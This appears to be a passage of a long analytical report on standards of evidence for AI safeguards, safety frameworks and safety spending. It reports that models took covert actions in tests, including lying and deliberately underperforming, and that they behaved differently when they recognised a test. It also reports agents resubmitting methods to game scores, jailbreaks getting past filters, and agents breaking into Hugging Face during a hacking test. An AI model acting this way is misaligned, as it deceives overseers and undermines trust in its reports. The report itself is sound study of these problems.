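The newest design had about a quarter as many breaches per attempt as the first. But the two designs had only 14 breaches in total, so the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from 99 per cent fewer to 80 per cent more, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.15. Anthropic's evidence that the new design is cheaper is much stronger than its evidence that it is safer. This is enough to prefer the new design under the expected-value rule, unless a developer has some other reason to think it weaker. A developer that required reliable evidence of better protection would reject it.

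These intervals are probably too narrow because the attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds a promising idea will try many variations of it.

### Training models not to deceive

Unlike a filter, which leaves the model itself unchanged, safety training tries to change how the model behaves. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to prevent "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the researchers counted covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such actions before acting.

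The evaluation used 26 test set-ups covering more than 180 simulated environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes this as a roughly thirtyfold reduction on tests unlike the training examples. The newsletter article *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent in a collection of realistic chats, where a model might, for instance, claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. The two results are not directly comparable because they were measured differently.

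The models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks and decreased when they inserted them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that do not look like tests.

Suppose o3 recognised half of the tests before the training and nine-tenths afterwards, and took no covert actions in the tests it recognised. Its rate of covert actions in the tests it mistook for real use would then have fallen from 26 to 4 per cent. That is a reduction of 85 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in the published figures, and the remaining rate is ten times the published 0.4 per cent.

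Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were dealing with real users, but the models still judged 15 to 55 per cent of the interactions to be tests. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues suggest that some models misbehave in tests to give safety researchers the interesting result they seem to want. If so, the tests exaggerate both the original problem and the benefit of the training. The study's methods could not clearly separate this explanation from real scheming.

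In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They gave four models opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case of sabotage. But two of the models, the only ones checked for this, mentioned that they might be in a test in 12.7 to 36.3 per cent of cases. On ordinary coding tasks, models could hardly tell the institute's simulations from real use. They still found the sabotage scenarios suspicious, partly because such high-stakes situations are rare in practice.

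*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would not be reliable. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that more tests of the same kind would not help, because a safe model and an unsafe one can produce identical results in any finite set of tests if a model's behaviour depends on cues that distinguish tests from real use.

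### Remedies designed by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a small open model and scored each method on three to five sets of test questions. The researchers kept another set hidden from the agents.

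For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden set. If the methods had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The methods also reduced most of the faults in simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding training hardware.

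The best methods also scored higher than proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, whom Chen and colleagues paid 150 dollars an hour. This comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. The hidden questions protect well against it because the agents could not pick methods that happened to score well on them.

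The check for side effects was weaker. A method failed only if the trained model's 95 per cent interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. If the test had 500 questions and the untrained model answered 60 per cent correctly, each interval would extend about 4 percentage points either side of the score. A method could then lower the score by 8 points and still pass. A developer would need an equivalence test to show that the damage is small.

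Agents may also exploit chance error deliberately. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives more weight to honest mistakes. Much safety research can't be scored against test questions, and if both the agents and the people checking their work miss the same error, a developer may be confident in a safety measure that does not work.

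### The harm that a safeguard could prevent

A filter can prevent only the harm that an unfiltered model would add. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure that directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety classifiers switched off.

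Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help may therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. People in the AI group were also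 ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Some benefit is therefore likely, but the pooled analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

If a perfect filter gave AI users the same success rate as people with only the internet, it would prevent a share of 1 − 1 ÷ *r* of the AI users' successes, where *r* is their original success rate divided by the internet-only rate. That share is 30 per cent at the central estimate of *r*, 1.42, and 62 per cent at the upper end of the interval. At the lower end, AI help would be holding novices back, so blocking it would raise the number of successes by 35 per cent.

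These percentages apply to novices using mid-2025 models. A stronger model, or a user more skilled at prompting, might raise the ratio, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their ratio as a worst-case estimate. The trial also cannot show whether AI models lead more people to try. Even a filter that blocks 95 per cent of jailbreaks therefore has an uncertain benefit, because the harm each jailbreak would cause is uncertain.

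### Small samples, clusters and zero failures

The usual 95 per cent interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies a bell-curve approximation for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of AI models with 3 to 100 questions to see how often such intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, they did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions, even less often. Many specialised tests are this small because an expert has to write each question.

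The approximation fails completely when a model passes or fails every question. For a failure rate *p* estimated from *n* trials, the standard error is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The interval then shrinks to a single point, so 20 answers without a failure would appear to prove that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions, because both keep a sensible width in these cases.

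There is also a quick calculation for this case, known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, a model that performed a million similar tasks would fail about 10,000 times. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

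Near-copies among the prompts weaken such a result. If 300 prompts consist of 30 families of ten, and a model that resists one prompt in a family resists them all, the developer has only 30 independent trials and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and covers how to use earlier results to plan the precision of an evaluation.

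The results for Anthropic's second filter and for the anti-scheming training both come from clustered tests. The 5,681 jailbreak attempts all targeted the same ten questions. If 5 per cent succeeded and the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from 4.4 to 5.6 per cent. With a correlation of only 0.05 between attempts on the same question, it would run from about 2 to 8 per cent. Either way, the fall from 86 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The anti-scheming result is less certain because the evaluation used only 26 set-ups. Even if the training had worked in all of them, and they were a random sample of the situations a model will meet, the training could still fail in about 11 per cent of situations.

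### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

A systematic error, unlike chance error, shifts the result in the same direction however many trials the developer runs. Such errors can arise when models recognise that they are being tested, or when attackers adapt to the safety measure. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of Anthropic's first design further, attackers found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average. The number found also depends on who is looking. For the third design in the table, the paid attackers found none that matched the detail of an unprotected model's answers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. However, two of the attacks that got past the filter also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent.

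Changes to the model can remove a safeguard's effect. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI and Apollo trained a model against covert actions, further training that rewarded only performance made these actions more common again. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly reports that training on harmless data erased behaviour that researchers had installed in a model but preserved the model's abilities. External filters should be less vulnerable to this than trained behaviour, but Anthropic's newest filter depends partly on the internal activity of a particular model, so the company must refit that part for each new model.

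Tests also measure only proxies for harm. Many of the best attacks on Anthropic's prototype exploited the automated grader, for instance by producing very long answers that happened to contain the phrases it checked for. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have helped a criminal much less than their scores suggest. Chen and colleagues likewise describe their test questions and simulated conversations as only proxies for misbehaviour in real use.

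The company in the worked example can include such errors in its interval if it is willing to guess their size. Suppose its engineers think that the safeguard's effect in real use may differ from its effect in the test by an amount that follows a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *b*. If this difference is independent of the chance error, the variances add:

total standard error = √(*s*² + *b*²)

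A larger test reduces *s* but leaves *b* unchanged. The table shows the resulting 95 per cent intervals for incidents prevented per 10,000 sessions, if each test gives an estimate of 12.

| Sessions per group | Chance error only | With *b* = 5 | With *b* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −6.8 to 30.8 | −9.2 to 33.2 | −12.5 to 36.5 |
| 50,000 | 3.6 to 20.4 | −0.9 to 24.9 | −5.8 to 29.8 |
| Unlimited | exactly 12 | 2.2 to 21.8 | −3.7 to 27.7 |

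With 50,000 sessions per group, the result is statistically significant if the company considers only chance error, but not if it also includes either value of *b*. If *b* is above about 6.1, a test of this kind that gives an estimate of 12 cannot exclude zero, however many sessions it includes, so a company that insisted on significance would never adopt the safeguard.

The expected-value rule also gives a different result, because a less precise estimate must be shrunk further toward the prior. After the larger test, the manager with the sceptical prior expected the safeguard to prevent 6.9 incidents, just enough to justify adopting it. With *b* at 5, the manager expects it to prevent only 4.4 and rejects it.

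Assuming that errors in the estimate average zero is often too generous, because attackers adapt only in ways that make the safeguard less effective. If they learn to get around it in half of the cases it would otherwise have stopped, its effect falls from 12 prevented incidents to six, the break-even number. The company should then lower the estimate as well as widen the interval.

### What would narrow the doubt

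The most useful information would be a record of how far earlier test results differed from results in use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for AI models, proposes comparing test scores with incident reports and user complaints. A developer that did this for its safeguards could estimate *b* from the spread of the differences instead of guessing it, much as empirical Bayes estimates a prior. Ten past safeguards would give an estimate within roughly a quarter of *b*'s value, if the new safeguard resembles the old ones.

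Real use already provides good evidence about the drawbacks of safety measures. Anthropic measured its newest filter's refusal rate directly by running it on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. Prevented harm is much harder to measure this way, because serious attempts are rare and a developer can't responsibly leave a random group of users unprotected against the worst attempts. For milder harms, such as false claims about finished work, developers can run a randomized comparison in ordinary use.

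A control group also helps to identify what caused an improvement. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a small share of conversations chosen to reward beneficial behaviour. A second model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded only for general helpfulness, and it did not improve significantly over the starting point on representative tests. This suggests that the rewards for beneficial behaviour caused the first model's improvement, though comparing the two trained models directly is better evidence than comparing each with the baseline. Of the 53 evaluations that differed from the training data, 16 used data from real use, which makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

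Developers who have to rely on simulations can measure how strongly the results depend on the model recognizing that it is being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo did by adding and removing remarks about testing. They can also repeat the tests after every round of training. For filters, the best protection against overconfidence is to keep paying skilled outsiders to attack the system after its release, and to publish how many hours each breach took. A rise from 30 hours to 300 would be evidence of better protection even if the attackers always succeeded eventually.

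## Which rules AI developers follow

AI developers usually have to choose safeguards before they have a record of how earlier ones performed. Many have published the rules they intend to follow in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In a typical framework, the developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it will apply to a model with that capability. The developer must then judge whether a model has the capability and whether the safeguards work.

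### Acting on a danger that may not exist

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters on requests about weapons and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Under its policy, it had to apply them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold, which it could no longer do. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in internal tests the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models.

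OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

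In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary but said the company was strengthening its safeguards throughout training. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September.

In each case the developer followed a precautionary rule with the three parts Steel identifies. The damage is a catastrophe, the required knowledge is only that the developer can't rule it out, and the remedy is extra safeguards.

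Because the precaution is fairly cheap, the expected-value rule could easily lead to the same decisions. Suppose a filter costs 50 million dollars a year and has an even chance of stopping an attack that would do 100 billion dollars of harm. The filter is worth its cost if the probability of such an attack is above one in a thousand, and a developer who can't rule the attack out may well think it is more likely than that. The two rules can lead to different decisions when the precaution is expensive. If the developer instead delays the model, at a cost of 5 billion dollars and with the same chance of preventing the attack, the probability of an attack has to be above 10 per cent for the delay to be worth its cost.

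### Safety cases

A developer that treats a model as dangerous then needs reason to think its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also minimize the risks sufficiently during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. At this stage, doubt about whether a safeguard works counts against relying on it, as it does under the reliability-based rule.

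The usual way to set out such grounds is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. The writer divides an overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so that a critic can look for the weakest claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

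Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this form. Anthropic makes eight main claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by working against the company's intentions. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm even if it has missed such misalignment.

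Such an argument is much weaker if its claims could fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests have missed a dangerous tendency, and a 10 per cent chance that monitoring would fail to contain it. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But a model that can fool the tests may also fool the monitors, and in the worst case the chance of both is 10 per cent.

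Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how improbable a catastrophe must be for its safeguards to count as adequate. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI. The decision-maker in Gärdenfors and Sahlin's procedure chooses the minimum reliability as a separate step. A developer that hasn't stated a minimum can decide how much evidence is enough after seeing the evidence, when it already has a product waiting to be released.

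In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before frontier training runs, not just before release. The argument is that a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. Two months earlier, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such safety cases are hard to make because the model doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to rely on results from earlier models and forecasts of what further training will add. A strict standard would therefore rule out many harmless training runs, and a lenient one would add little protection.

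### Rivals and the promise to pause

Both companies also take their competitors' actions into account. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. In a footnote, it said it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

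Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The current version, which took effect in July, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer of sufficiently dangerous models make a strong argument for their safety, but Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

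Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it at least matches their protections, as far as it can tell.

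The new policy also explicitly introduces the expected-value rule. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may also use marginal risk analysis, which argues that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models impose anyway. If the industry-wide risk is high and this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint directors.

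OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment to its safety requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

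Marginal reasoning is correct for a single decision when rivals' behaviour is fixed, but it can lead a group of developers to a bad result. Suppose five developers could each release a poorly protected model worth 100 million dollars to its users. The first release would let attackers cause 600 million dollars of harm, and further releases wouldn't add to it. If no other developer will release, each should hold back. But if each expects another to go ahead, each sees a benefit of 100 million dollars and no extra harm, so all five release, producing 500 million dollars of benefit and 600 million of harm in total. An agreement or a law could prevent this, and Anthropic says third-party governance of all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

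### Which standards fit together

Developers therefore accept weak evidence that a danger exists but require strong evidence that a safeguard works. They have two decisions to make about a safeguard, whether to install it and whether to rely on it as a reason to release the model, so using different standards of proof is not necessarily inconsistent. The table shows the results of different standards when the evidence about both the danger and the safeguard is weak.

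| Treat the danger as real if | Treat the safeguard as effective if | Result on thin evidence | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | It may help (to install it), but only if shown to work (to rely on it) | Install the safeguard and hold back the model | Yes, doubt always counts against release |
| It is possible | Shown to work, even to install it | If the model is already in use, leave its users unprotected | No, doubt about the remedy cancels the precaution |
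| It is possible | It may help, even to rely on it | Release the model with a safeguard that may fail | Only if the developer weighs the probabilities |
| Shown to be real | Shown to work | Release the model without the safeguard | Yes, but doubt always favours release |

The company in the worked example could reasonably use the standards in the first row. The company's test is a fair reason to install the safeguard if the safeguard is cheap enough, but a poor reason to allow a dangerous new use that would be acceptable only with the safeguard.

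Coherent standards can still be too strict. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *q* the probability that the safeguard works, *L* the harm if the model is dangerous and the safeguard fails, and *B* the benefit of release. Under the expected-value rule, the developer should release the model if:

*p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* < *B*

With *L* at 100 billion dollars, *B* at 5 billion and *p* at 10 per cent, the safeguard needs only a better than 50 per cent chance of working. A developer who treats the possible danger as certain replaces *p* with 1 and needs more than 95 per cent confidence in the safeguard, and so accepts only a tenth as much risk that it will fail. That is defensible if nobody can estimate *p*, as in the cases for which Gardiner defends maximin, or if most of the people at risk gain nothing from the release. If *p* is known to be small, however, the developer can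 forgo benefits larger than the expected loss.

Anthropic's clauses on competitors set a third standard of evidence. The company's promises to delay take effect only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't have enough information. Doubt about rivals therefore removes the obligation to wait, whereas doubt about the model or its safeguards counts against release. Anthropic's evidence about rivals is probably its weakest, because they keep their unreleased models secret.

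### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much the standard of evidence matters. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the baseline rate happen in one. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of models would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

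In February 2026, when an older version of this threshold applied, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found this increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In August it estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined the unredacted report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, which would turn ninefold growth into 76-fold growth.

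METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's own assessment that the rate of progress had roughly doubled since late 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

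These figures would have been enough to trigger the stricter safeguards under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required it to rule out a doubling, but not under a rule that required reliable evidence of one. The current policy lies between the two. Anthropic has to determine that it observes or expects a doubling, but automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of it.

On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Allowing this is a sensible precaution, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is already finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

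### The delays of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026, for different reasons. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It was responding to the harm done by the Hugging Face break-in and to the possible harm suggested by early results on Astra.

At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security first. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It also put off the general release of some models until it is better at detecting misuse, and is trying out a rule against using each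 new, more capable model for capability research until 14 days after training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for capability research.

These are temporary and reversible precautions, which makes them easier to justify than a permanent halt. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*|

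He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to make it safe. Six weeks is a long time when leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

Amodei describes these steps as voluntary, and in April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic takes precautions, but not that it does so because of its written rule.

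### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments face the same choice of standards when they decide whether to regulate developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people.

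In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues want governments to base AI policy on evidence about the risks and about which remedies work. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster, for instance by encouraging developers to test models before release and protecting independent researchers who look for faults.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to calls for evidence-based policy. They value evidence too, but warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set too high a standard of evidence for regulating. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues argue that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways for governments to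 do this.

The two groups largely agree about rules that produce information. Such rules are less of a burden than a ban, and the information can greatly improve later decisions, so they are easy to defend under any of the four decision rules. The groups disagree about whether to restrict development in the meantime, and Casper and colleagues have the stronger point about incentives. Developers hold most of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof lets them influence how long it waits.

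Even a cooperative developer has reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

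### What the European code asks for

The European Union has chosen a standard for cases where evidence is limited. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the code and a California law, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

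Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. They must define in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks fall within those levels. They must also leave a safety margin in case they are wrong, for example because tests underestimate a model's abilities or attackers get round its safeguards.

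Suppose a developer will accept at most ten serious incidents a year and expects six. If its past estimates have been too low by up to a factor of two, it should allow for 12 and withhold the model. The less it knows, the larger the margin should be, so greater uncertainty makes release harder to justify. But the code largely lets the developer set the acceptable level and the margin, so even a very small margin could satisfy the code's wording.

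### Records that would test the rules

A written rule governs a decision only if the developer would have decided differently without it. Evidence of this comes mainly from cases in which following the rule required extra money or time. When the rule was easy to follow, the developer would probably have done the same without it.

It is a warning sign when a developer changes a rule shortly before the rule would apply. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May, eight days before it released its first ASL-3 model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Anthropic published both changes with its reasons, and the changes may have been sensible. Outsiders could judge this better if they had a record of when Anthropic first discussed each change and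 whether it already knew that it would miss the old standard.

Records of failures are also useful. In 2024 Anthropic listed four times it had departed from the letter of its policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. Its August 2026 Risk Report includes a more serious lapse. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised a past rating of chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap shows why developers need to check that the safeguards they have promised to maintain are running.

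Outside reviewers can test whether the evidence supports a developer's decision, if the developer lets them publish. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a later review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but redacted nothing. Readers can't tell from published reviews alone how often a developer uses such a veto.

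Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. To show whether the rule shapes its decisions, a developer would have to record, before each one, its estimates of the danger and of the safeguard's effect, and the level of risk at which it would hold the model back. The records would have to include models it delayed or never released. Outsiders could then check whether the developer kept to its own limits and compare its estimates with what happened later.

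## How much to spend on AI safety, and on what

Governments and developers also have to decide how much to spend on safety and how to divide the money. Under the expected-value rule, they should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of expected harm. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) used this rule to calculate what the United States should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone.

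### Jones's model

A typical person divides an income between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk of extinction, *x*. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as spending rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, and *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *βV*

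Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction, or utility, that consumption brings. At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety gains exactly as much as it costs:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the utility a person loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Economists call this a first-order condition. Jones rearranges it to find *s*, the share of income to spend:

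*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

In this version, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, or 180 times annual consumption per person. If *η* is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, *s* is about 1.8 per cent.

For a more exact answer, Jones assumes a formula for the risk:

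δ(*x*) = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ* × e^(−*αx*))

Spending can remove only a share *φ* of the original risk *δ*₀, and *α* determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets *α* by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a full year's GDP on reducing it.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (*δ*₀) | 1 per cent | 0 to 2 per cent |
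| Share of the risk that money can remove (*φ*) | 50 per cent | 0 to 100 per cent |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (*ξ*) | 50 per cent | 0 to 99 per cent |
| Value of a life | 10 million dollars | 5 to 15 million dollars |
| Years until the danger (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level falls to 5.9 per cent. If a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best level falls to 12.5 per cent, because the country then needs less money to remove most of that risk. These figures leave out people who are not yet born. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5 per cent.

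The country should spend nothing if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. In Jones's approximation, that happens when:

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

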